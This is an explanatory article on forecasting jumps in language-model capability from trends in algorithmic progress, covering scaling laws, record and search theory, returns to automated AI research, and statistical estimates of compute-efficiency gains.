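# Forecasting jumps in AI capability from long-run trends in algorithmic progress

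## What is being forecast and how it is measured

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, improve for two broad reasons. Developers train them with more computing power, and researchers find methods that get more out of the same computing power. The second is usually called algorithmic progress. AI forecasts rely heavily on it because a good enough method can replace a much larger computer. It is harder to project than growth in computing power, because a company can announce a data centre two years before it opens but nobody can announce an invention in advance.

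Recurrent networks, which read text one piece at a time, had been the best language models since at least 2012, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field. By 2016 the leading kind was the LSTM. A forecaster that year who wanted to predict how good language models would be in 2020 could reasonably have extended either of two trends: the performance of LSTMs as they grew, or the field's overall rate of improvement, whatever the design. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design that nearly every leading language model has used since. Extending the LSTM trend would have excluded gains from any new design, while extending the overall trend would have allowed for them without showing what the design would be or when it would come. Forecasters at the end of 2026 face the same choice, with the transformer in place of the LSTM.

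### Training compute and loss

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that this takes. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, use the standard approximation of six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens of training text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Producing a prediction takes two operations per parameter per token, and working out how to correct it takes about four more. A model with 2.5 billion parameters that trains on 200 billion tokens therefore uses about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

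Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. Post-training is what developers do to the model afterwards, such as fine-tuning it on examples of good answers or rewarding it for solving problems correctly. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, said in November 2026 that pretraining creates a model's latent abilities and later techniques draw them out, though newer methods can blur the boundary.

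Loss, also called log-perplexity, is the usual measure of pretraining performance. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, calculated on text the model never saw in training. Lower loss is better. A loss of 2.9 (in natural logarithms) means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 18 equally likely tokens.

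Loss cannot fall to zero, because text is not fully predictable. Many words could follow "she opened the", and no amount of training would let a model always predict which one the author picked. Loss therefore has a floor, and the part above it is called the reducible loss. Researchers cannot observe the floor directly, so they estimate it by fitting curves to their results. Pachocki says OpenAI does not know where the floor is for its own test data.

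Two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that scores vary with the data set and with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so loss per token can rise even when the model is no worse.

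A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates loss to the resources that went into training. In its simplest form it is

L = E + aC^(−k)

where L is the loss, E the floor and C the training compute. The constant a sets the height of the curve and the exponent k sets how quickly it falls. With k = 0.1, cutting the reducible loss by a tenth takes about 2.9 times the compute, because 0.9 raised to the power −10 is about 2.9. Suppose the floor is 1.9 and a model has a loss of 2.9. Nearly tripling its compute brings the loss down to 2.8. Halving the reducible loss would take about a thousand times the compute.

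Ho and colleagues start from the law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the loss, E is its irreducible part, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The A/N^α term is large when the model is small, and the B/D^β term is large when training text is scarce. If a developer always divides compute between N and D in the best way, both terms shrink at the same rate as compute grows, and the reducible loss is proportional to 1/C^k, where C is compute and k = αβ/(α + β). Exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 give a k of about 0.15, at which cutting the reducible loss by a tenth takes about twice the compute. Small differences in k have very large effects over many orders of magnitude of compute, which is one reason to be careful with long extrapolations.

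### Architectures and training recipes

Each scaling law is specific to a particular way of training, which includes the architecture and the training recipe. The architecture is the basic design of the network, and the training recipe is the other choices that define training, apart from the data.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory from each step to the next. Learned gates control what enters that memory, what stays and what the network uses for its next prediction. Each step needs the result of the one before it, which wastes much of the capacity of chips built to do thousands of operations at once.

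The transformer replaces the running memory with a mechanism called attention. At each position, attention computes how relevant each earlier token is, however far back, and mixes in information from those tokens accordingly. During training, the transformer can do this for all positions in a text at once.

A mixture-of-experts model is usually a transformer in which many parallel blocks, called "experts", replace some of the large blocks inside each layer. A small routing component sends each token to only a few experts, so the model can have far more parameters without a matching rise in compute per token.

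The recipe includes the optimizer (the rule that updates the parameters after each batch of text), the learning rate (how big those updates are), and normalization (a rescaling step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range). It also includes how compute is split between model size and data. The 3 × 10²¹ FLOP from the earlier example could instead train a model with 5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and the loss would generally differ.

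*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses "algorithm" to cover both architecture and recipe, which is convenient for measurement. For forecasting, the distinction between a new architecture and an improved old one matters somewhat, but it is not sharp. Counting mixture-of-experts as a new design rather than a refined transformer, for example, makes the field look like one that keeps replacing its architectures rather than one dominated by a single architecture since 2017.

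### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Researchers measure how much better one method is than another by how much less compute it needs to reach the same loss. If the older method needs 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 1 × 10²¹, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is 3. Comparing losses directly is less informative, because a drop of 0.1 takes little compute when the loss is far above its floor and a lot when it is close. The older method is called the reference algorithm, and a gain can be interpreted only if the reference algorithm is specified.

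In the simplest case, the gain is the same at every amount of compute. The new method trained with C then performs like the old one trained with 3C, and substituting 3C into the scaling law changes only the constant a, not the floor or the exponent. On a log-log plot of reducible loss against compute, each method is a straight line, and the new line is parallel to the old one and to its left. Other gains grow with compute, so the lines spread apart. Detecting these scale-dependent gains requires experiments at several sizes.

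Researchers often define effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain, according to a post in Epoch AI's newsletter. A developer who trains the new method with 2 × 10²² FLOP has an effective compute of 6 × 10²² FLOP relative to the old method. This puts hardware and better methods on one scale. If training compute grows fourfold each year and the gain grows threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. With k = 0.1, the reducible loss then falls by about 22% a year, compared with about 13% without the better methods.

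The conversion also works for measures other than loss. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) applies it to post-training techniques, including better prompting and tool use. It estimates how much extra training compute would have raised a model's test score by the same amount. This puts improvements in test scores and loss in the same units, but they are improvements at different things, so a method equivalent to five times the training compute on one may be equivalent to more or less on the other.

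The measured rate of algorithmic progress can depend on how progress is defined. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), a post by the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho, describes several choices that matter. One is the performance level used for the comparison. Another is the metric, since loss has fallen fairly steadily, whereas the length of text a model can handle at once grew slowly and then rose sharply after 2022. The direction of comparison also matters. One can ask how much more compute 2020 methods would need to match a 2024 model, or how much less compute 2024 methods would need to match a 2020 model. The two answers agree if the gain is constant but may differ otherwise, and Ho complains that discussions often conflate them.

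Strictly, algorithmic progress is a fall in the compute needed for a given performance because of better algorithms. But many measurements also include gains from better training data, because they compare whole models as developers released them, and newer models learn from better text. In an opinion post for Epoch AI's newsletter, one researcher therefore uses the term "software progress" and suggests that the common term, "algorithmic progress", is probably a bit of a misnomer.

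### What counts as a jump

A capability jump is a gain well above what the previous trend predicted for that date. Its size is how many years earlier the gain came than it would have if progress had continued at the previous rate. People call almost any impressive new model a jump, but the claim can't be tested without a trend to compare the model against.

This measure follows *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* by AI Impacts, a group that has studied abrupt advances across many technologies. The method starts with the last data point and the earlier rate of progress, converts the new advance into years of progress at that rate, and subtracts the years that actually passed. In the group's example, a quantity stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.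 For quantities that grow exponentially, the same calculation uses ratios. If effective compute had been rising tenfold a year and the next model, a year later, showed a thousandfold rise, that would be three years of progress in one, a jump of two years.

AI Impacts records only jumps of ten years or more, with a separate category for those above a hundred. Those thresholds suit ships and bridges, which have centuries of records. Modern language models are less than two decades old, and a jump of two or three years would make most forecasts about them badly wrong.

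A departure counts as a jump only if at least two earlier points establish a trend. A sudden catch-up to the old line after a long standstill does not count. AI Impacts treats one surprising point as a jump, and starts to expect the faster rate to last only after two in a row. A single jump moves the line up once, while a change of rate makes it steeper from then on, so the two lead to very different forecasts five years out. Even with these rules, someone has to judge whether the old trend was clear enough for a departure to mean anything. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls a jump that passes this judgement "robust".

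A model's loss can also jump without a jump in what the model can do, and the reverse can happen too. Suppose a task takes ten steps, all of which must be right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes the task in about 11% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes it in about 60%. Steady improvement in per-step accuracy can therefore look like a sudden gain in ability if only completed tasks are counted. Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand that particular abilities would appear at particular losses in OpenAI's models. He also expects that as loss nears its floor, ever smaller drops will go with larger leaps in ability.

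Capability can also rise without a fall in loss. Chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, has greatly improved what models can do, but Pachocki notes that it does not lower their loss. A forecaster who tracked only loss would have missed this improvement, so a forecast of a jump has to specify which measure it refers to.

### Two models of progress

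In the search model, progress comes from trying many candidate algorithms and keeping the best. Tillman describes one version in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), in which researchers draw improvements from a pool, and the rate of progress depends on how often they find one and how good it is. On this view, the transformer was a particularly good draw. A forecaster who accepts the search model should extrapolate the architecture-independent trend, which is the rate of progress across successive architectures regardless of which one produced it, and should allow for occasional large finds. The economist Robin Hanson takes this approach in Overcoming Bias' *AI Architecture*. He treats the long record of past progress as the best basis for estimates and sees recent advances as within its usual variation. However, a forecaster can't tell from the record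 when large finds will occur, or whether the pool is still as rich as it used to be.

In the fixed-architecture model, progress comes from scaling and refining one known design. The forecaster takes the scaling law for today's architecture, finds the loss it predicts at the compute developers plan to use, and adds an allowance for improvements to the recipe. This is more precise than forecasting with the other model, and companies have been comfortable investing in scaling. Ilya Sutskever, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that scaling a known recipe is a "very low-risk way of investing your resources", whereas research means sending people off to come up with something. He dated an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and thought that research was coming back. If he is right, each model fits some years better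 than others, and a forecaster also has to guess which kind of period comes next. The fixed-architecture model cannot be used to estimate how much a new architecture would add.

The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that this gap does much harm. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he recommends extrapolating from current language models even to readers who think a new approach will have to replace them. He argues that developers will not risk switching while scaling still works, so a new approach will most likely take over where the old one stalls and continue at about the same rate. If so, the old architecture's trend would be a fair guide even after developers stop using it. But this argument assumes that the new approach arrives when the old one stalls. If a new method is already much better at the same compute, developers have a reason to switch long before any stall,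 and capability would jump above the trend.

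## Theory: what progress by search would look like

How often a new method should land far above the trend depends on how common very good ideas are compared with good ones. Economists have studied this question since at least the 1990s to explain why productivity grows at a fairly steady rate while the number of researchers multiplies. In their models, discovery is a series of random draws, and only the best one is used. The same arithmetic applies to AI research, though the models were not designed for it.

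### Keeping the best of many draws

In the search model, a try is a record if it beats all the earlier ones. If the tries are independent and come from the same distribution, the nth try has a 1/n chance of being a record, because the best of n tries is equally likely to be in any position. Krug stresses in *Records in a changing world* that this holds for any distribution. A search should produce about 5 records in its first hundred tries, 7 or 8 in its first thousand and only 14 in its first million.

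Records soon become rare if effort stays constant, but they keep coming if it grows exponentially. When each year has twice as many tries as the one before, the latest year always accounts for about half of all tries so far, so it has about a 50% chance of containing the best one. Krug describes an early use of this model for Olympic records. The pool of athletes grew by only about 8% between Games, too slowly to explain how often records fell. Athletes must also have been getting better on average, which also produces a steady flow of records.

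Record theory says when records come. How big they are depends on the tail of the distribution, the part that covers exceptionally good draws.

Suppose each draw is the natural logarithm of an algorithm's efficiency, so that adding 1 multiplies efficiency by about 2.7. Suppose also that the draws follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the chance of a draw above x is e^(−x). The expected best of n draws is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 2.9 for 10 draws, 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in draws adds about 2.3, so if the number of draws grows exponentially, efficiency does too. Because the calculation doesn't depend on a particular architecture, a search like this could produce one steady trend through LSTMs, transformers and later architectures.

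Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, reached the same result by starting from data on research, patents and productivity. He published the model in 1997 as *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*. American companies employed far more scientists and engineers than they had in the 1950s, yet the number of domestic patents per year had barely changed, and productivity was still rising. In Kortum's model, researchers draw production techniques at random, and a technique earns a patent only if it beats the best existing one for the same product. Exponentially growing research then yields a constant flow of patents. That flow produces steady growth only if the average patent is the same percentage improvement however good the existing technique is. Kortum proved that only Pareto (power-law) distributions have this property. The logarithm of a Pareto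 variable has an exponential tail, so this is the case just described.

### Thin and heavy tails

The table shows how the expected best draw grows under three assumptions about the logarithm of efficiency.

| Distribution of log efficiency | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Average step from one record to the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (thin tail) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | Shrinks |
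| Exponential | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 | Stays the same |
| Power law with exponent 2 (heavy tail) | 5.7 | 17.7 | 56 | Grows with the current best |

With a normal distribution, each tenfold increase in effort produces less progress than the one before. The economist Matt Clancy illustrates this in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. Beating a current best of 0 takes two tries on average, beating 1 takes about six, and beating 5 takes more than three million. Progress therefore slows even when effort grows exponentially, and the big surprises come early. If the distribution has a hard upper limit, progress eventually stops.

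The exponential tail is the dividing line because it is memoryless. Wergen (2012) explains in *Records in stochastic processes* that the draws exceeding any given value are again exponentially distributed above it. Each new record is therefore the old record plus a fresh draw from the original distribution, so the expected improvement does not depend on how far the search has come.

With the heavy tail in the table, the chance of a draw above x is 1/x². The next record therefore has a one in four chance of at least doubling the current best, whatever its value. Since each draw is the logarithm of an algorithm's efficiency, doubling it means squaring the efficiency. If the best known algorithm were a thousand times as efficient as the reference algorithm, the next record would have a one in four chance of being at least a million times as efficient as the reference. Records would be no more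 frequent than with a thin tail, but a single one could be far larger than all earlier progress, so extrapolation would be close to worthless.

### How often a search should jump

In the exponential case, if the total number of tries doubles every year, records arrive at an average rate of ln 2, or about 0.69 a year, which is one every 17 months. The chance that a given record is worth at least y years of average progress is 2^(−y). One record in eight is therefore worth three years or more, and one of these should come along every 11 or 12 years. A record worth at least five years should come about every 46 years. Some large records follow a long period without any and only bring the field back to its trend line, so real jumps would be somewhat rarer. These results don't depend on the mean of the distribution, but they do depend on how fast effort grows. Faster growth makes progress smoother.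 If tries grew tenfold a year, only one record in a thousand would be worth three years or more.

In this model, a jump also brings forward progress that would have come later. Suppose a company finds in 2027 an algorithm that the trend would have delivered in 2032. The discovery doesn't improve later draws. Each new try is only 1/32 as likely to beat it as to beat an on-trend algorithm, so the record will probably stand for years while the trend catches up. A forecaster who moved the whole trend line up after the jump would overestimate later algorithms.

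Real companies, though, can combine improvements instead of keeping only the best algorithm. A better optimizer can be used with a better normalization method, and the gains may multiply. Suppose a training recipe has ten parts, each with its own search, and the average step in each is a tenth as large. The overall trend is the same as before, but records are ten times as frequent and much smaller. A single improvement worth a year of progress would now occur about once in 150 years. Kortum's model is smooth for this reason, since its economy contains a great many products. A forecaster can therefore tell almost nothing about future jumps from the speed of a trend, and needs to know the sizes of the individual improvements.

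There is little public information on those sizes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that leading AI companies regularly find improvements, many of them worth about 1.2 times the compute, some about 2 times and a very few about 10 times. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes the passage in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). An exponential tail with a mean of 0.5 would give a similar mix, with a quarter of the improvements worth at least 2 times and one in a hundred worth at least 10 times. A somewhat heavier tail would also give a similar mix, and the two differ mainly in how often they produce gains of 100 or 1,000 times.

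### Where the draws come from

Kortum's result depends on a rather special distribution. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, finds that growth does not need this distribution if the number of draws rises fast enough.

He starts from a theorem about the best of K draws. For large K and almost any continuous distribution, the chance that the next draw beats the current best is about 1/K, apart from some random variation. The best draw is therefore roughly the value that a single draw has a 1/K chance of exceeding. If efficiency itself (rather than its logarithm) has an exponential tail, that value is proportional to ln K. Exponential growth in K then raises efficiency by the same absolute amount each year, so the percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

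Jones recovers exponential growth by treating ideas as recipes. A recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, so there are 2^N possible recipes, about a million for twenty ingredients and a trillion for forty. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, the number of recipes grows so fast that the best one improves exponentially even with a thin tail. In his subtitle, Jones calls this "a combinatorial march down an exponential tail". With Kortum's Pareto tail, the same increase in recipes would make growth explode. A steady trend is therefore compatible with either a fat tail and a moderately growing number of tries, or a thin tail and an enormous number of tries.

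The two models differ in how big the ideas are. In Kortum's, each useful idea is a sizeable percentage improvement, so a constant flow of ideas is enough for steady growth. In Jones's, the typical idea is only slightly better than the last, so steady growth needs more and more of them. Kortum could point to about 40,000 patents granted to American inventors in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. Jones replies that the US granted 390,000 patents in 2019, 186,000 of them to Americans, and that the yearly number of "breakthrough" patents rose more than twentyfold over the period he examines. However, changes in patent law make the totals harder to compare over time, and breakthrough patents were fairly flat from 1950 to 1980. The evidence somewhat favours Jones's model for the economy as a whole, but it does not settle which model fits AI.

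One reason to doubt that Jones's model fits AI is the cost of testing ideas. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, also treats new ideas as combinations of old ones, but in his model people's ability to process ideas limits growth, since there are always plenty of untried ones. Clancy illustrates this with a stock of 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of pairs work, the stock grows to 149, then to 210, and after a few more rounds it grows explosively. If testing a pair costs a million dollars, the entire US GDP of 2020 would have paid for 21 million tests. Clancy's sixth round would need 153 million, so from then on the testing budget would limit how fast the stock grows.

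Clancy notes that progress in Jones's model would slow down if every combination took time and resources to evaluate. Jones answers that researchers dismiss most bad combinations at a glance, as a cook would dismiss chicken ice cream. That seems less true of machine learning, where people often can't tell whether a change helps until they train a model with it. Small training runs take little compute, but their results can be misleading. Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good only at small scale, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. The number of serious tries in AI therefore probably depends on researchers' time and computing budgets, as in Weitzman's model. If those grow exponentially, a steady trend needs something close to Kortum's tail.

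All these calculations also assume independent draws. Real algorithms are mostly variations on earlier ones, so trying a thousand tweaks to the transformer explores much less than trying a thousand unrelated designs would. Jones leaves correlated draws to later research. They matter a lot for AI because a new architecture may make a new set of improvements possible.

### One pool of improvements or several

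Forethought contrasts two pictures of where improvements come from. In one, they all come from a single pool that does not depend on compute. A larger computer lets researchers run more experiments, but larger experiments do not make good ideas easier to spot. An improvement equivalent to tripling compute today would have the same effect if someone found it two years later. In this picture, past progress shows how fast people find algorithms, and the trend should continue even if training runs stop growing.

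In the other picture, more improvements become available as compute grows. Many gains depend on scale, and some are too small to notice until training runs reach a certain size. An idea equivalent to tripling compute today might be equivalent to a hundredfold increase in a few years, because developers would be using it in much larger models. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built transformer would then beat an LSTM by perhaps a hundredfold, compared with a thousandfold for a well-built one, and researchers could hardly miss it.

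If new pools open as compute grows, the gain available from an undiscovered idea keeps growing until someone finds the idea, whereas with a single pool it stays the same. The largest jumps should therefore come from good ideas that people overlooked during a rapid expansion of compute. But the growing gain also makes these ideas easier to notice, which limits how long they stay overlooked. More often, an idea would bring a modest gain at first, and the gain would grow over the following years. To a forecaster who compares each new model with an old reference algorithm, that growth would look like a stream of new inventions.

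It is unclear how algorithmic progress would change if compute stopped growing. Past progress at a fixed amount of compute was slower than the headline rates suggest, which is a reason to lower the forecast. But the pools of algorithms that nobody has been able to reach may be richer than the old ones. Forethought gives the example of a world whose training runs have reached 10³² FLOP, where researchers might find many algorithms that do nothing useful at 10²⁷ FLOP. We can't infer from past discoveries how rich those pools are.

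### How much room each design has

Byrnes describes an older disagreement about how much a given approach can improve once people start working on it. Some researchers think that people quickly get close to the best efficiency the available data and hardware allow, and that only a new paradigm raises that limit. Byrnes loosely associates this view with the AI researcher Paul Christiano and mostly shares it. Others expect a long tail of refinements that take thousands of person-years to find and together improve efficiency by orders of magnitude.

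Byrnes thinks language models fit the low-ceiling view. He credits the transformer with a huge gain, and thinks developers chose its settings well from early on, except that they balanced model size and data wrongly until 2022. He estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 gave less than a tenfold gain in total, or about 30% a year. Gains from running models more efficiently also have a ceiling, because a chip can't be more than 100% busy.

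Amodei gave a very different estimate in 2025, guessing that algorithmic progress was running at about 4-fold a year. Byrnes calculates that Amodei's view implies at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years, and suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it uses falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers get it back up to 60%. Amodei might count this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although the extra chips already appear in the growth of compute. This explanation is plausible but speculative. Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models, and his figures are rough guesses. Amodei knows his company's methods but gave no breakdown of his number.

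The disagreement matters for forecasting because it affects whether progress comes in jumps. If each design has a low ceiling, a new one brings a large gain, people use up most of its potential within a few years, and then only compute and data improve results until the next design. The fixed-architecture model works well between new designs but fails when one arrives. If there is a long tail of refinements, a new design starts out rough and competes with an old one that thousands of people have polished. It may need years to pull ahead, and the switch may hardly show in the trend.

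### Returns to research

So far, research effort has come from outside the model. That changes if AI systems do the research, because better software then means more research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, analyse this feedback with a single number, the returns to research, or r. It is the number of times that AI software doubles in efficiency when the cumulative research effort doubles. (They count an improvement in capability as a doubling if it is as useful for research as running twice as many copies.)

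In the search model, if log efficiency has an exponential tail with mean λ, the best of K draws has an efficiency roughly proportional to K^λ, so r equals λ. Kortum cites estimates of r for industry in general that are mostly below 0.1. If r is 0.1, doubling all the research ever done would raise productivity by about 7%. Estimates for software are far higher.

Eth and Davidson explain the threshold with a toy example. A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up without limit, reaching infinity after eight months in the toy model. The threshold, r = 1, is where each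 doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last. Twice as many researchers then do twice the work in the same time, so growth stays exponential. In symbols, effort adds to K at a rate proportional to K^r, which makes K reach infinity in finite time only if r is above 1.

For image recognition, Eth and Davidson cite an estimate for r of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other areas of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Their own best guess for AI is between 1 and 4. They also show that an r below 1 would not make progress slow at first. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

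They accept that r must fall eventually, because there is a limit to what a fixed amount of hardware can do. The way it falls again depends on the tail. With an exponential tail, r stays constant, while with a thin tail it declines as the search goes on. Even an exactly correct measurement of 1.4 would therefore not guarantee that acceleration lasts.

A larger problem is that all these estimates come from years when compute was growing quickly, and researchers may have needed the extra compute for experiments. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also make experiments less compute-intensive, so a fixed set of chips can run more of them over time. This helps less if the informative experiments have to be as large as the latest models. Epoch AI's newsletter also objects that if many gains are scale-dependent, part of the measured progress came from training larger models with algorithms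 people already had, and is wrongly counted as research progress in existing estimates.

The correction could easily change the forecast. Suppose software doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research, but half of those doublings came from growth in compute. With compute held fixed, r would be 0.7, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating into the predicted explosion. The post also gives a reason to revise r upwards, since its author thinks software is improving by a factor of about 10 a year, not the 3 that earlier analyses assumed. Overall, he considers an explosion less likely than he did before, without ruling it out.

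### Telling the models apart

The most direct test would be a complete log of a search, including the failures. If the improvements between successive records shrink in logarithmic terms while the number of tries grows steadily, the tail is thin. If the improvements stay about the same size, the tail is close to exponential. Public competitions to train a model as fast as possible come closest to such a log. The history of the field as a whole is too short for this test. If effort had doubled every year since 2012, a single search would have produced only about ten records by now. Ten steps are enough to estimate the average size to within about a third, but they provide very little evidence about finds that should happen once in fifty years.

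Researchers can more easily test whether improvements come from one pool or from pools that become available as compute grows, because experiments at several scales can detect gains that depend on scale. If training runs stopped growing and there were a single pool, algorithmic progress should continue at roughly the old pace as long as researchers could still run their experiments. If most of the gains had come from scaling up known algorithms, the measured rate of progress should drop almost immediately.

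If a new architecture has a low ceiling, most of the improvement at a fixed amount of compute, on the same data, should come soon after it arrives, with smaller gains later. A long tail of refinements would keep efficiency rising for a decade or more. A jump that was a lucky draw from an old pool should be followed by a lull while the trend catches up. If progress instead continues at its old rate from the new, higher level, the find has probably opened a new pool, and the forecaster should move the whole trend line up.

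## Statistical estimates from published models

Developers have published enough detail about hundreds of language models to estimate how much compute each one used and how well it performed. Researchers infer the speed of algorithmic progress from this data in two ways. They can choose a score and track the least compute anyone needed to reach it each year, or they can fit a scaling law to all the models at once, with an added term for the date. Most estimates come to several-fold a year, but the uncertainty is much wider than a single number such as "threefold a year" suggests.

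### Following a fixed score

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later networks needed to match the image-recognition performance of AlexNet, the network that started the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test images in the ImageNet collection. They trained later architectures from scratch, mostly using public code, and counted the operations each one needed to match that figure. GoogLeNet (2014) needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, ShuffleNet v2 (2018) 25 times less and EfficientNet (2019) 44 times less.

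A 44-fold reduction in compute over seven years is about five and a half halvings, or one every 15 to 16 months, which is a factor of 1.7 a year. Small decisions affect the total. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images, and if its developers had stopped there, the reduction would have been 30-fold. The rate also varied between tasks. In machine translation, the transformer matched a 2014 recurrent network three years later with 1/61 of the compute, a halving every six months.

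The choice of score matters even more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated how long it took for the compute needed to reach several levels of ImageNet accuracy to halve. The halving time was 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and 0.67 months for 88%, which correspond to yearly gains of roughly 3-fold and 250,000-fold. Early models can reach an easy score with a little more compute but might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one, so better methods seem to save far more compute when the score is hard.

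The method has a more serious limitation for forecasting jumps. It measures gains only after some model first reaches the score, so it leaves out any compute that AlexNet itself saved over the methods of 2011. Hernandez and Brown think these first-time gains may be larger than the ones they measured. Their example is DQN, an early game-playing system, which could easily have needed at least a thousand times more compute than AlphaGo to play Go as well.

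### Adding a time term to a scaling law

Fitting a curve to all the models avoids having to choose a single score. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for 124 image-recognition models, treating accuracy as a function of compute, data and publication year. They found that better methods halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. They assumed a constant rate because they had too few early models to estimate a separate rate for each year, and they warn that the result is not evidence that progress was constant.

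Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. They collected test results on three standard sets of text, two from Wikipedia and one from the Penn Treebank, and had usable data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023. To keep a few papers from dominating, they used at most three models from each. Their fitted equation adds a time factor to both terms of the scaling law in parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

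L = (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

where Y is the publication date and Y₀ a reference year. A and B differ between the sets of text. The rates a and b are how fast each term shrinks per year if the size of the model and the amount of data stay the same. The equation has no floor, because these data give a poor estimate of one.

Dividing each yearly rate of progress by its scaling exponent converts a yearly fall in loss into a yearly saving in compute. The central estimates are a rate of a = 0.004 and an exponent of α = 0.068 for parameters, and a rate of b = 0.036 and an exponent of β = 0.040 for data. A year of progress is therefore equivalent to a growth rate of 0.004/0.068, or about 6%, in parameters and 0.036/0.040 = 0.9 in data, which multiplies data by e^0.9, or about 2.5. Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the two growth rates add up to 0.96.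 The compute needed to reach a given loss therefore falls by a factor of 2.6 a year, halving every 8.7 months.

The published figure is 8.4 months, the median over resampled versions of the data, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The paper rounds this to about 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14. Ho and colleagues also tried about 90 variants of the equation, and the ten that best predicted held-out models gave a median of 7.8 months with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6. Nearly all of the gain appears in the data term, but that split means little because neither a nor b is clearly different from zero. A high estimate of one comes with a low estimate of the other, so the data determine only their combined effect with any precision.

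The paper's best-known estimate is that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 improved performance as much as using about 22,000 times more compute would have. The table shows the total gain over nine and ten years implied by the central halving time and by each end of its interval.

| Halving time | Factor per year | Total over nine years | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3 months | 1.8 | 190 | 340 |
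| 8.4 months | 2.7 | 7,400 | 20,000 |
| 4.5 months | 6.3 | 17 million | 110 million |

The central estimate implies a 7,400-fold gain over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, a third of the published total. The published total fits a ten-year period, from the start of 2014 to the end of 2023. Ho and colleagues probably used that period, since they also report that training compute doubled every six months and grew about a million-fold, which takes ten years. The discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty in the rate, which puts the nine-year gain anywhere from about 200-fold to 17 million-fold. The published total is also an extrapolation, as Ho and colleagues point out that no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, and that some recent improvements may do little or nothing for small models.

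As a check, the paper also tracks the compute needed to reach fixed scores. The compute needed to match the language models Megatron-LM, GPT-2 and Gopher halved every 14.9, 5.9 and 6.9 months respectively, a reduction of between 1.7-fold and 4.1-fold a year. The paper gives these figures less weight because each depends on a handful of models.

### When compute and quality go together

The fitted equation assumes that everyone who publishes in a given year has equally good methods. This assumption is false, and *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how it can bias the result in either direction.

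If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, their low losses come partly from the data and partly from the methods. Of the two, the regression includes only the data, so it attributes the whole effect to data and overestimates the exponent β. Since the rate of progress is b divided by β, the estimated rate is then too low. The bias is reversed if laboratories with good methods use less data, perhaps because they can already beat their competitors with a modest training run. Large data sets then go with worse methods, so the estimate of β is too low and the estimated rate of progress is too high.

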